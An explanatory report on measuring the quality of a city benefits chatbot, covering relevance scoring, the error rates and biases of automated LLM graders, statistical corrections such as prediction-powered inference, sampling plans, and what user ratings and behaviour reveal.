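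Results for documents are poorer. Fernandes and colleagues compared the ratings of three models, each tested with two sets of instructions, to those of their four auditors. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.55 to 0.73 between auditors and 0.32 to 0.53 between models and auditors. Asking the models to give reasons first made hardly any difference.

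The models mostly erred by labelling irrelevant documents relevant. By the auditors' combined judgment, 63% of the documents were irrelevant to the query, but GPT-5 mini labelled only 26% irrelevant. Even when every auditor who judged a document had called it irrelevant, GPT-5 mini agreed only about half the time. A city that used such a grader would greatly overestimate the quality of its search. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, found the same bias in four small open models, which called 19–45% of passages relevant when human assessors had not. The models were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, and they tended to lower a passage's grade when the researchers shortened it without changing its meaning. These models are weak by current standards, and a stronger grader may do better.

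Generous graders can still be useful for comparing systems. In the 2025 round of TREC, a series of search evaluations organised by the US standards agency NIST, relevance was labelled on a five-point scale, and the best automated labels had agreement of only 0.30 to 0.34 with those of human assessors. Yet a group of models ranked the search systems in much the same order as the assessors did (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*). Errors on single documents partly cancel out over many queries, and a bias that raises every system's score about equally doesn't change the order. The benefits office could therefore trust a grader more to choose between two search settings than to establish that 90% of retrieved passages are relevant.

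*Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026) tested measures from four software libraries on business data. It advises operators to check any measure against human judgments on their own data, because it's hard to predict how well a measure will work. Checking a relevance measure requires a good number of irrelevant answers. The city may have to collect these deliberately, since a random sample from a decent chatbot contains few.

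### Relevant or not, correct or not

Relevance and correctness can combine in four ways. The table shows possible replies to the question about the income limit, which in this example is $1,800 a month. The last column gives invented counts for a random sample of 200 of the assistant's answers, ten of which are wrong.

| | Example reply | Answers in sample |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant and correct | "The limit is $1,800 a month." | 175 |
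| Relevant but wrong | "The limit is $2,100 a month." | 9 |
| Irrelevant but correct | "You can apply for the supplement online." | 15 |
| Irrelevant and wrong | "The benefits office is open on Sundays." (It is closed.) | 1 |

In this sample, 92% of answers are relevant and 95% are correct, but only 87.5% are both. The city could tell from the first two figures only that the third is between 87%, if no answer fails on both counts, and 92%, if every wrong answer is also irrelevant. To get the exact figure, it has to score each answer for relevance and correctness, then count those that are both.

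The table also shows why a relevance score is a poor way to look for errors. If the city sent all 16 irrelevant answers to an expert, it would find only one of the ten wrong ones. That is a hit rate of about 6%, hardly better than the 5% from picking answers at random. The other nine wrong answers are more dangerous because they're on topic, so a resident is less likely to notice the error than if they had asked about the income limit and got a bus timetable.

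### Ambiguous questions, false premises and refusals

Some questions are ambiguous. Another resident might ask "What's the income limit?" when the housing supplement and the heating grant have different limits. The assistant can guess, give both limits, or ask which benefit the resident means. The guess would probably score highest if relevance is measured by working backwards from the answer, because a reply with both limits contains extra material and a clarifying question contains no answer.

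People disagree about such cases too. One of the Brazilian queries was "rules of procedure", and both the court and its training institute have such rules. An auditor might count both sets as relevant, or only the court's, and might or might not include later amendments. Across the whole collection, 18% of documents received both "relevant" and "irrelevant" labels from different auditors, who had to infer each query's intent. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026) gives one remedy in its title. An operator can write down what the person needs before anyone grades, but for a live question the operator has to guess that need.

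The score also rewards an assistant for going along with a false premise. Suppose someone asks, "Now that the limit has gone up to $2,100, do I have to apply again?" when the limit hasn't gone up. A good reply corrects the mistake, but the questions a model generates from that reply would be about the size of the limit, while the user asked about applying. From the reply "Yes, you have to apply again under the new $2,100 limit," the model would generate the original question almost word for word, so the wrong reply scores higher. A rubric can prevent this by stating that correcting a false premise counts as addressing the question.

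Relevance scoring penalizes refusals most heavily. NomaDamas' *Response Relevancy* documents a copy of the Ragas method that sets the score to 0 if the reply is flagged as noncommittal for every generated question. "I don't know" gets this score whether or not the documents contained an answer. Rehman and colleagues left unanswerable questions out of their study for this reason. If 20 of 200 replies are justified refusals and the other 180 average 0.90, the overall score is 0.81. If a new version of the assistant makes up answers to those 20 questions, and these also average 0.90, the overall score rises to 0.90 even though the assistant has become worse.

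As with accuracy, it's better to count refusals separately and check whether each was justified. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) separates the opposite fault, in which a model gives a wrong answer when it should have abstained, from incomplete answers and misread questions. Refusals can be hard for a grader to recognise. In Dang and colleagues' test on Vietnamese news, one older model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, correctly labelled 47% of non-answers when it chose between all the labels at once. When it first checked whether the chatbot had avoided the question, it labelled 97% of them correctly, but the share of wrong answers it caught fell from 74% to 55%.

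### Purposes that take a whole conversation to appear

Search engine research often calls purpose relevance "usefulness". *LLM-Driven Usefulness Judgment for Web Search Evaluation* (2025) argues that relevance alone is insufficient because usefulness more directly reflects whether people reach their goals. But the text often doesn't include the goal. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* says the Ragas formula ensures that output is pertinent to the user's intent. The formula uses only the question and the reply, however, so it would give full credit to the instructions for cancelling the supplement.

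To judge whether an answer serves a person's purpose, a grader needs at least the whole conversation, and preferably some facts about the person's situation. Even then, *LLM-Driven Usefulness Labeling for IR Evaluation* (2025) found that models performed low to moderately as graders, and did better on short search sessions than on long ones. Part of the problem may be that models count too many facts as relevant. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), people judged about 20% of the facts about a user relevant to a request, while models judged 40–60% relevant. Such a grader might reward a reply for mentioning the resident's age when her age has no bearing on the rules.

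Later turns in a conversation also depend on earlier ones. If the resident follows up with "And my husband?", no one can judge the reply without knowing that she had asked about reporting a new job. A model can rewrite each question so that it stands alone, as *RAG-DIVE* (2026) requires for the questions in its simulated conversations. But if the rewrite is wrong, the grader scores even a good reply against the wrong question.

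Scoring turn by turn can also miss a need that the resident never states. She may ask whether to report the job, by when, and on which form, and get a relevant answer each time, yet never learn what she most needs to know, that her payments will fall next month. The TREC evaluation's method would help here, although its organisers designed it for long single questions. They split each question into parts and list the facts that a good answer should contain, marking some as vital. A part counts as covered if the answer fully supplies at least one of its facts. In the fully manual assessment, the best system covered 70% of the parts but supplied only 39% of the vital facts, so covering the parts of a question is much easier than supplying the facts that matter most.

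The city could write such a list for a new job, with the effect on payments as one of the vital facts, and check whole conversations against it. Staff who handle these cases would know what belongs on it. The city could also write lists for other common situations, such as a move or a new baby, but not for every reason people use the assistant.

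## How far can an error rate from an automated grader be trusted?

Suppose the city wants to publish one number, the share of the benefits assistant's answers that are wrong. It can rely on experts' verdicts on a random sample or on an automated grader's verdicts on all 20,000 answers a day. The error from sampling shrinks as the sample grows. The grader's error doesn't, because a grader that fails one correct answer in twenty will do so however many answers it reads. A sound estimate has to deal with both errors at once, which usually means that experts label some of the answers the grader has also scored. (A label here is an expert's verdict that an answer is right or wrong.)

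### How 5% becomes 8.25%

Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that a grader marks as wrong, and specificity is the share of right answers that it marks as right. Say the city's grader has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95, which are realistic figures. Dang and colleagues tried six models as graders, using a single prompt and giving them reference answers to compare with. The models correctly marked 94–98% of the right answers but only 65–81% of the wrong ones. Current models may do better, but they have no reference answers for live conversations.

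With 1,000 wrong answers among the day's 20,000, the grader's verdicts come out like this.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked wrong | 700 | 950 | 1,650 |
| Marked right | 300 | 18,050 | 18,350 |
| Total | 1,000 | 19,000 | 20,000 |

The grader flags 1,650 of 20,000 answers, so the city's dashboard shows an error rate of 8.25% when the true rate is 5%. Only 700 of the flagged answers (42%) are wrong. Right answers outnumber wrong ones nineteen to one, so even a 5% false alarm rate produces 950 mistaken flags, more than the 700 errors the grader catches.

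Small changes in specificity therefore have a large effect on the error rate the dashboard shows. If specificity slips to 0.93, perhaps because a supplier has updated the grader's model, the false alarms rise from 950 to 1,330 and the dashboard shows an error rate of 10.15%, even though the chatbot hasn't changed. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which did most to popularise automated graders, warned that absolute scores are likely to fluctuate when the grader model changes.

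Changing a grader's prompt can reduce one kind of mistake but increase the other. When Dang and colleagues let GPT-4o mini reason in up to three steps, it caught every wrong answer but recognised only 79% of the right ones. On the city's traffic, a grader with those error rates would mark about 4,000 correct answers a day as wrong.

### Why percentage agreement is a poor guide

Developers often defend a grader by reporting how often it agrees with people. The 2023 paper found that GPT-4 agreed with human evaluators more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other, and *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) still cites this as a reason to use graders in place of people. But that figure comes from choosing the better of two answers, where both outcomes are common. A decent chatbot rarely gives wrong answers, so a high agreement rate is weak evidence that a grader can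 catch them. The city's grader agrees with the truth on 93.75% of answers, while a program that marked every answer right would agree on 95% without catching any errors.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a grader's agreement with experts also puts only loose limits on the error rate. A grader might agree with experts on 94% of answers when the true error rate is 5%. If it misses every error, the remaining disagreements are false alarms on 1% of answers, and the dashboard shows an error rate of 1%. If it catches every error, all the disagreements are false alarms, and the dashboard shows 11%.

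Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, so the program that passes every answer scores 0. But kappa depends on how common errors are. The city's grader has a kappa of 0.50 at an error rate of 5%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, its kappa would be 0.65 if half the answers were wrong.

For this reason, *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends Youden's J, a measure from medical testing equal to sensitivity + specificity − 1. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for guessing, and it doesn't depend on the chatbot's error rate. J is also the factor by which a grader shrinks real differences. With the city's J of 0.65, a fall in the true error rate from 5% to 4% appears on the dashboard as a fall from 8.25% to 7.60%.

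Collot and colleagues compare two graders on 1,000 labelled responses, of which 83 violated a policy. The first grader caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms. The second flagged fewer responses, catching 47 violations and raising 69 false alarms. The second grader matches the labels more often (90% against 85%) but has a lower J (0.49 against 0.61), so it is worse at showing differences between models. It may still suit an office whose staff read every flagged answer, since 41% of its flags are correct, compared with 32% of the first grader's.

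### Working back to the true rate

If an operator knows a grader's sensitivity and specificity, it can undo the distortion. The observed rate consists of the wrong answers that the grader catches plus the right answers that it fails:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

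and therefore

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the city, the estimated true error rate is (0.0825 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.0325/0.65, which is 5%. Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, propose it for automated graders and point out that the raw score can err in either direction. The city's dashboard overstates the error rate when the true rate is below about 14% and understates it when the true rate is higher.

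The corrected error rate is reliable only if the sensitivity and specificity used to calculate it are accurate. If specificity had fallen to 0.93 and the city still used 0.95, the formula would turn the displayed 10.15% into 7.9%. With specificity set at 0.95, an observed rate below 5% would produce a negative error rate, indicating that at least one of the inputs is wrong.

The city has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from human labels. A random sample of 500 answers contains about 25 wrong ones, so the estimate of sensitivity is based on 25 answers and has a 95% margin of error of about ±18 percentage points. The estimate of specificity is based on the other 475 and has a margin of about ±2 points. Specificity is still the bigger problem because it applies to the 95% of answers that are correct. An uncertainty of ±2 points in specificity becomes ±2.9 points in the corrected error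 rate.

When the grader has scored so many answers that chance in the observed rate no longer matters, the variance of the corrected rate is

[(1 − e)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₁ + e² × Se(1 − Se)/m₂] / J²

where e is the true rate, Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of right and wrong answers among those labelled. The city's figures give 0.000263. The square root is 1.62 percentage points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of ±3.2 points.

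### What 500 labels are worth

The city could also ignore the grader and report the share of the 500 answers that the experts found wrong. The margin for a single rate from a random sample is 1.96 × √(e(1 − e)/n), which here is ±1.9 points. The corrected figure is much less precise than this, even if it draws on millions of grader scores, because the correction uses the labels only to estimate the grader's errors and discards their most direct evidence, the number of the 500 answers that were wrong.

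Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the experts' result and uses the grader to adjust it:

estimate = h + λ × (G − g)

Here h is the share of labelled answers that experts found wrong, g is the share of those same answers that the grader marked wrong, and G is the share of all answers in the traffic that the grader marked wrong. The weight λ sets how much the estimate relies on the grader. Suppose experts find 30 of the 500 labelled answers wrong (6.0%), and the grader marks 48 of the same 500 wrong (9.6%) but only 8.25% of all answers. The sample seems to contain a larger share of wrong answers than the traffic as a whole, so the estimate is adjusted down from 6.0%. With λ at 0.41, it is 6.0 + 0.41 × (8.25 − 9.6), or about 5.4%.

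In the original version λ is 1. The tuned version uses the λ that makes the variance smallest. With unlimited grader scores, and r for the observed rate, that is

λ = e(Se − r) / (r(1 − r))

For the city, this is 0.05 × (0.70 − 0.0825) / (0.0825 × 0.9175), or 0.41. The table compares the methods using formulas from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The last column shows how many labels would give the same margin without a grader.

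| Estimate from 500 random labels | 95% margin (points) | Equivalent labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | ±3.2 | 180 |
| PPI with λ = 1 | ±2.2 | 390 |
| Human labels alone | ±1.9 | 500 |
| PPI with tuned λ | ±1.6 | 680 |

In large samples, the tuned version is at least as precise as the labels alone, because λ falls to 0 if the grader is useless. Chen and colleagues prove that for right-or-wrong verdicts it is also the most precise estimate that a large random sample of labels allows. Even so, grading every answer automatically has saved the city only 180 labels, or 15 hours of expert time.

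Dorner and colleagues show that the more closely a grader's verdicts correlate with the true ones, the fewer labels are needed. Collot and colleagues' two graders are practically equal by this measure, with correlations of 0.43 and 0.42, although one looked clearly better by agreement and the other by J. Dorner and colleagues also show that if the grader is no more accurate than the chatbot, no unbiased method can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, the number fell by more than half only when the best models graded much weaker ones. A city can try to exceed this limit by giving the grader information the chatbot lacks, such as an up-to-date list of deadlines.

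The plain correction has one advantage, in that it can reuse old labels. Suppose the city labelled its 500 answers in spring, and the true error rate has since doubled to 10%. The dashboard now shows 11.5%, which the correction adjusts to exactly 10%, provided that sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. The tuned combination assumes that the labels come from current traffic, so with the spring labels it would report 6.3%. Lee and colleagues prefer the correction for this reason, although they concede that it often has the larger variance. By their formula, at the city's error rate, a grader would need a sensitivity and specificity of about 96% each before the correction beat human labels alone. They tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, and none was accurate enough for the correction to do so, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the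 closest. On an easier benchmark, the much weaker GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

But a grader's sensitivity and specificity can change, particularly when the chatbot's model changes. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade two models' answers to biology questions. Its J was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 for those from Gemma 3. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate, but with one calibration shared by both models, the correction put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The tuned combination, with labels for each model, correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points. Fiedler advises reporting sensitivity, specificity and J with every corrected figure, and weakening the claim when J is low.

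The benefits office should therefore label new answers whenever it changes the chatbot or the grader. If it can label answers only once, it should use the correction with great caution, or not at all.

### Choosing which answers to label

The margin of error shrinks slowly as more answers are labeled. For an error rate near 5%, a margin of ±1 point takes about 1,825 randomly sampled answers, or about 150 hours of labeling at five minutes each, and ±0.5 points takes four times as many. The usual formula, a normal approximation, is unreliable for small samples. If two of 100 answers are wrong, it gives an interval from −0.7% to 4.7%, while an exact calculation gives 0.2% to 7.0%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using it with fewer than a few hundred data points.

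The city can get more from the same 500 labels by choosing them differently. In stratified sampling, an operator divides the answers into groups, samples each group separately, and weights the results by group size. The grader has already made two useful groups, the 8.25% of answers that it flagged, of which 42% are wrong, and the 91.75% that it passed, of which 1.6% are wrong. The error rate is then

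0.0825 × (share wrong among labelled flagged answers) + 0.9175 × (share wrong among labelled passed answers)

The margin is smallest when the number of answers sampled from each group is proportional to the group's size times its standard deviation. Here that means 130 flagged answers and 370 passed ones, which gives a margin of ±1.4 points, the same as labeling 960 answers chosen at random. The experts would also see about 61 wrong answers instead of 25, so the people who repair the chatbot would have more examples to study. But 61 out of 500 is 12%, so someone who forgot to weight each group by its share of all answers would report more than double the true rate.

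The passed answers can't be left out, because they contain all 300 errors a day that the grader misses. The plan for which answers to label should also be fixed in advance. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on PPI assumes that earlier results don't influence which items people label next. An expert who finds a bad answer and then labels ten similar ones breaks that assumption. Newer methods allow adaptive choices, but they need a record of how those choices were made.

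The margin is wider when labels come in groups. A city that wants to judge relevance may well sample whole conversations, and answers in one conversation tend to be right or wrong together. If every conversation has k answers and the correlation between them is c, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)c. With 100 conversations of five answers each and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2, so the margin from 500 labels is ±2.8 points instead of ±1.9. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a general formula and finds that on one reading test, with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one that ignored grouping. Drawing single answers at random from the whole day avoids most of the problem, because few users would appear twice.

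A random sample is least informative about errors that are rare and severe, such as telling someone to stop a benefit that pays their rent. Suppose the experts find no such error in 500 answers. If the true rate is s, the chance of this is (1 − s)⁵⁰⁰, which is about 5% when s is 0.6%. Rates up to 0.6% are thus compatible with the sample at the usual 95% level. At 20,000 answers a day, that could mean up to 120 severe errors daily. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the rate after n answers with no severe error is about 3/n. To lower the limit to ten severe errors a day, the city would need to check 6,000 answers and find none, which would take 500 hours.

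### What graders favour

The grader's mistakes depend partly on who wrote the answer and how it reads, but all the calculations treat mistakes as equally likely for all answers of the same quality.

Graders often favour models from their own family. This is hard to measure because those models' answers may be better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, got around this by holding the answers fixed and changing the grader. They had models from four open families choose between pairs of answers, with no model grading its own, and collected 9,312 verdicts. Each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from their own family's grader than from the other three. Simply comparing which answers each grader favoured would have shown a strong bias in Qwen and almost none in Yi, mainly because Qwen wrote better answers. The preference seems to be related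 to familiarity, since text from a grader's own family was more predictable to it, and controlling for this removed 61% of the effect.

Automated graders can favor their own answers even when the criteria are clear. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using requirements that a program can verify, such as writing without commas. When an answer failed a requirement, some graders were over 50% more likely to pass it if they had written it themselves. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice with more subjective criteria, the bias moved models' scores by up to 10 points. A majority vote among graders from five model families reduced the bias without eliminating it.

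Not all graders show this bias, though. *Play Favorites* (2025) found family bias in GPT and Claude graders but not in Llama or Mistral ones, and *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test graded by several leading models, found no strong sign of it. The city would have to check its own chatbot and grader to know whether the bias affects them. If it switched the chatbot to a model from the grader's family, and the grader's sensitivity fell to 0.60 while its specificity rose to 0.97, the error rate on the dashboard would fall from 8.25% to 5.85% even though the chatbot gave as many wrong answers as before.

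An answer's length can also bias a grader. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that all five of the 2026 language models it tested as graders favoured wordier answers. The direction varied in *Judging the Judges* (2026), where Llama favoured padded answers, Claude favoured shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. The best-known bias of earlier graders, towards whichever answer comes first or second, had almost disappeared in the five 2026 models, but the older open models tested by Awuni and colleagues reversed 55% of their choices when the order changed.

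An operator can try to correct for length statistically, but longer answers are sometimes better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that the correction made the grader worse at finding the best summaries in a set where people also preferred the longer ones.

Automated graders have also given higher marks to answers that sound confident. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), models scored confident and hedged versions of job-interview answers, and the confident versions averaged 3.28 against 2.61 for the hedged ones. Strong recent graders seem less affected. Claude Opus 4.6 scored above 0.95 on a test of confidence bias in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), before any correction. An operator with an older or cheaper grader could test for the bias by adding "I think" to a few dozen correct answers and grading them again.

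### When the grader and the chatbot make the same mistake

A grader without a reference answer has to rely on its own knowledge or what it can look up, and it tends to give wrong answers too much credit, according to research cited in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026). Reference answers help, but a grader that has only the reference to go by will mark down a correct answer that the reference omits.

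The worst case for an operator is a mistake that the chatbot and the grader share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used models' own answers to grade other models and checked the results against the true answers. Each grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same ones. The effect was strongest when the grader and the model came from the same provider. Graders understated the accuracy of models stronger than themselves. The paper recommends calibrating each pair of model and grader separately against known answers, which fits Fiedler's results.

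Using several graders helps less than their number suggests, because their errors can coincide. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that leading models are more accurate graders than smaller open ones, but that their remaining errors coincide more. On one benchmark, the errors of leading graders from different providers had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as between Gemini models. By the formula for clustered answers, three such graders provide about as much evidence as 1.6 independent graders. Pairs of one leading and one open model had a correlation of 0.07, so a mixed panel provides more independent evidence, though its majority vote isn't always more accurate. Adding a different kind of grader may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested models built only to make decisions and found that language models repeated nearly all of one such model's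 most confident errors.

Sharing a source has the same effect on the grader and the chatbot as sharing training, as with the 30-day reply and last year's page. So the grader can have an overall sensitivity of 0.70 and still miss every error that comes from an outdated page. Comparing its grades with human labels reveals this only if the experts work from the current rules and not from the chatbot's documents.

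### How reliable are the human labels?

All the methods above assume that the experts' verdicts are correct, but people disagree about answers quite often. In OpenAI's comparison, human checkers and the grader differed on a quarter of claims. Awuni and colleagues had three researchers compare 400 pairs of answers, then dropped one researcher for failing quality criteria set in advance. The other two gave the same verdict on 66.5% of pairs (kappa 0.48). *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 matched human preferences in 68% of about 55,000 comparisons, and some of the mismatches probably come from disagreement among the people. Preferences vary more than judgments of fact, so benefits experts with the rules in front of them should agree more often. Still, *EuroExec* (2026), which relied on experts to judge answers to executives' questions, acknowledges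 that another group of evaluators would have produced different numbers.

Many disagreements are about what counts as wrong. One question in the Vietnamese news test asked what type of coins a treasure contained. The reference answer described 2,584 silver coins, with their dates and the kings on them, and the chatbot answered only that there were silver coins. Some annotators accepted this and others called it incomplete. In *Climate Finance Bench* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet's agreement with human graders on 330 answers was 84% when "incomplete" counted together with "correct", but 69% when it didn't.

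When wrong answers are rare, even a few labeling mistakes can distort the measured error rate, just as the grader's false alarms can. If the city's experts overlook 10% of wrong answers and wrongly fail 2% of right ones, they will measure a true error rate of 5% as 6.4% (4.5 points from real errors and 1.9 from false ones). More labels would make this figure more precise but not more accurate, and PPI would reproduce it. The false failures are easier to fix. A second expert can recheck every answer that the first one fails, which for 500 random answers means about 32 extra checks, or less than three hours' work. Overlooked errors are harder to find because they are scattered among the 468 answers that passed.

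## What do ratings, surveys and user behaviour record?

An expert needs about five minutes to check one of the benefits assistant's answers. Residents already read the answers to their own questions, and some of them react. Explicit feedback is what users say when asked, such as a thumbs up or down or a survey score. Implicit feedback is what they do or write unasked, such as rephrasing a question, objecting or leaving. Both take little effort to collect, but an operator can rarely tell from a reaction alone whether the answer was right.

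### Nine signals and their opposite readings

| Signal | What produces it | One reading | The opposite reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs down | The user presses a button beside the answer | The answer is wrong | The answer is right, but the user dislikes the rule |
| High survey score | The user answers a question after the chat | The chatbot solved the problem | The chatbot was quick and polite, but the problem remains |
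| Side-by-side choice | The service shows two answers and the user picks one | The chosen answer is good | Both are bad, and the other one is worse |
| Rephrasing | The user asks again in other words | The chatbot misunderstood | The answer helped the user ask something more precise |
| Written correction | The user writes that the answer is wrong | The chatbot made a mistake | The user is mistaken |
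| Copying | The user copies text from the answer | The answer is useful | The user doubts it and wants to check it elsewhere |
| Abandonment | The user stops writing | The user has what they needed | The user gave up |
| Transfer to a human | The user asks for a person, or the chatbot hands over | The chatbot failed | The chatbot recognised a case that needs a person |
| Return visit | The same user comes back | The user trusts the chatbot | The first answer didn't solve the problem |

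A survey score can change even if the answers stay the same. GOV.UK Chat took 10.7 seconds on average to reply, and satisfaction rose when the Government Digital Service simulated faster replies in tests.

Side-by-side choices record which of two answers users prefer, but not how satisfied they are with either. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026), five computer science students compared ordinary AI-written research reports with personalised ones, and all five preferred the personalised ones. But when 21 other users rated the output of an improved version of the system piece by piece, they were dissatisfied with 27% of it.

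Rephrased questions are hard to count because a program has to distinguish them from new ones. In *Using LLMs to Investigate Correlations of Conversational Follow-up Queries with User Satisfaction* (2024), a language model classified 247 follow-up queries from a lab study by type. Its labels matched human labels for 71% of them.

Users may ask for a human for reasons that have little to do with the chatbot's answer. In the GOV.UK Chat pilots, some people wanted an adviser with access to their personal information, which the chatbot didn't have. An operator can also reduce transfers by hiding the telephone number, but that would annoy people. *Customers are not forgiving of chatbots after a negative experience* (Gibson, 2026) reports findings by the research firm Gartner that 87% of customers surveyed called access to a person essential when companies use generative AI for customer service,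 and that only 27% of customers would try a chatbot again after a bad experience.

Losing unhappy users can make satisfaction look better. Suppose 700 of 1,000 residents are satisfied with their first conversation and all come back, but only 27% of the other 300 do. The returning group has 700 satisfied residents and 81 dissatisfied ones. If nobody changes their mind, satisfaction rises from 70% on the first visit to about 90% on the second, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

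### How many users respond, and which ones

Few people press the rating buttons on a chatbot's replies. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google's developers use. The 372 developers in the sample wrote about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 replies, or 0.6%.

Surveys usually get higher response rates. The GOV.UK app study received 45 survey responses, equal to 7% of the 641 people who had access, and the earlier web pilot received 576, equal to 6% of its 10,136 users. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (Park, Cha and Rhim, 2018) reports that 16.2% of customers answered a satisfaction question after live chats with Samsung's human support agents. Sounding Board, a social chatbot for Amazon's Alexa, got ratings for 43% of its longer conversations because the platform asked each user for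 a score at the end (*Sounding Board*, 2018). People who have signed up for a study answer most often. In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), 11 participants submitted 96 feedback forms for 111 conversations.

People choose whether to respond, and their choice often depends on how the conversation went, so those who respond are not a random sample. If they were, a low response rate would not matter much, because even 1% of the city's 20,000 daily answers would be 200 ratings a day.

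The bias can go in either direction. At Samsung, the customers who rated their chats seem to have been happier than those who didn't. They rated 79.7% of their chats average or better. Park and colleagues trained a neural network to predict ratings from the text and timing of the rated chats, and it predicted that only 45.5% of the unrated chats would be average or better. If those predictions are right, about 51% of all chats were average or better. However, the network was trained only on rated chats, so its predictions for unrated ones may be inaccurate, and its errors could account for part of the gap.

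Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, assume that users mostly respond when something has gone wrong. They simulated users rating answers from a public dataset, 62% of which counted as good. The simulated users were up to ten times as likely to leave a rating on a bad answer as on a good one, and only 26% of their ratings were positive.

An operator can't tell from the ratings which of these situations it is in. Let q be the share of answers that please users, a the share of pleased users who rate, and b the share of displeased users who rate. Then

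share of positive ratings = qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)

Suppose the benefits assistant gives 20,000 answers a day and 80% of them please residents. If 1% of pleased residents and 4% of displeased ones press a button, the city receives 160 thumbs up and 160 thumbs down a day. It would receive the same counts if only 50% of answers pleased residents and everyone were equally likely to press (1.6%). More ratings won't help the city tell these cases apart, because it has only two counts from which to work out the share of answers that please residents and the rate at which each group presses a button.

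Morandi and Viswanathan address this by adding assumptions about a and b, namely that pleased users respond about 7% of the time and that displeased users are typically 1.5 to 6 times as likely to respond. This raised their estimate from 26% to 55%, with an interval from 38% to 72%, which includes the true figure. But 7% was also the average rate they had built into the simulation. They suggest that operators can get such figures from their own feedback channel. However, the channel shows only how many ratings of each kind arrive, which also depends on q. When the simulated users responded without regard to quality, the correction increased the error from 2.5 percentage points for the raw average to 12.5.

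The people who respond also differ in other ways. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey about AI assistants, 81% of those who finished the questionnaire used one daily, compared with 29% of those who completed only part of it. The two groups' satisfaction with ChatGPT didn't differ significantly, but only 20 of the partial responders had rated it. More agreeable people also gave conversational agents higher ratings in *Understanding How People Rate Their Conversations* (2022).

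These differences make it risky to compare ratings between topics. *Working with AI* (2025), a study of Microsoft's Copilot, used thumbs ratings for many kinds of work. The researchers worried that people who do certain tasks are more critical raters, so they also had a language model judge whether Copilot had completed each task. The city would face the same problem if it compared ratings from people asking about parking permits with ratings from people whose benefits it had just cut.

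### What 114 thumbs-down presses contain

The following figures are invented. The benefits assistant gives 20,000 answers a day, of which 1,000 are wrong. Residents recognise 300 of these errors and press thumbs down on 5% of the ones they recognise. They also press thumbs down on 0.5% of all other answers, perhaps because they dislike the rule or the wait.

| Thumbs-down presses a day | 1,000 errors, 300 recognised | 2,000 errors, 200 recognised | 2,000 errors, 600 recognised |
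|---|---|---|---|
| On recognised errors | 15 | 10 | 30 |
| On unrecognised errors | 3.5 | 9 | 7 |
| On right answers | 95 | 90 | 90 |
| Total | about 114 | 109 | 127 |

About 16% of the 114 presses concern wrong answers. The rest concern right answers, because there are many more of them and a few annoy people.

In the middle column, the number of errors has doubled but thumbs-down presses have fallen from 114 to 109. This could happen if an update fixed errors that residents notice, such as a wrong office address, but introduced wrong deadlines that look plausible. A dashboard that tracked only thumbs down would show a small improvement.

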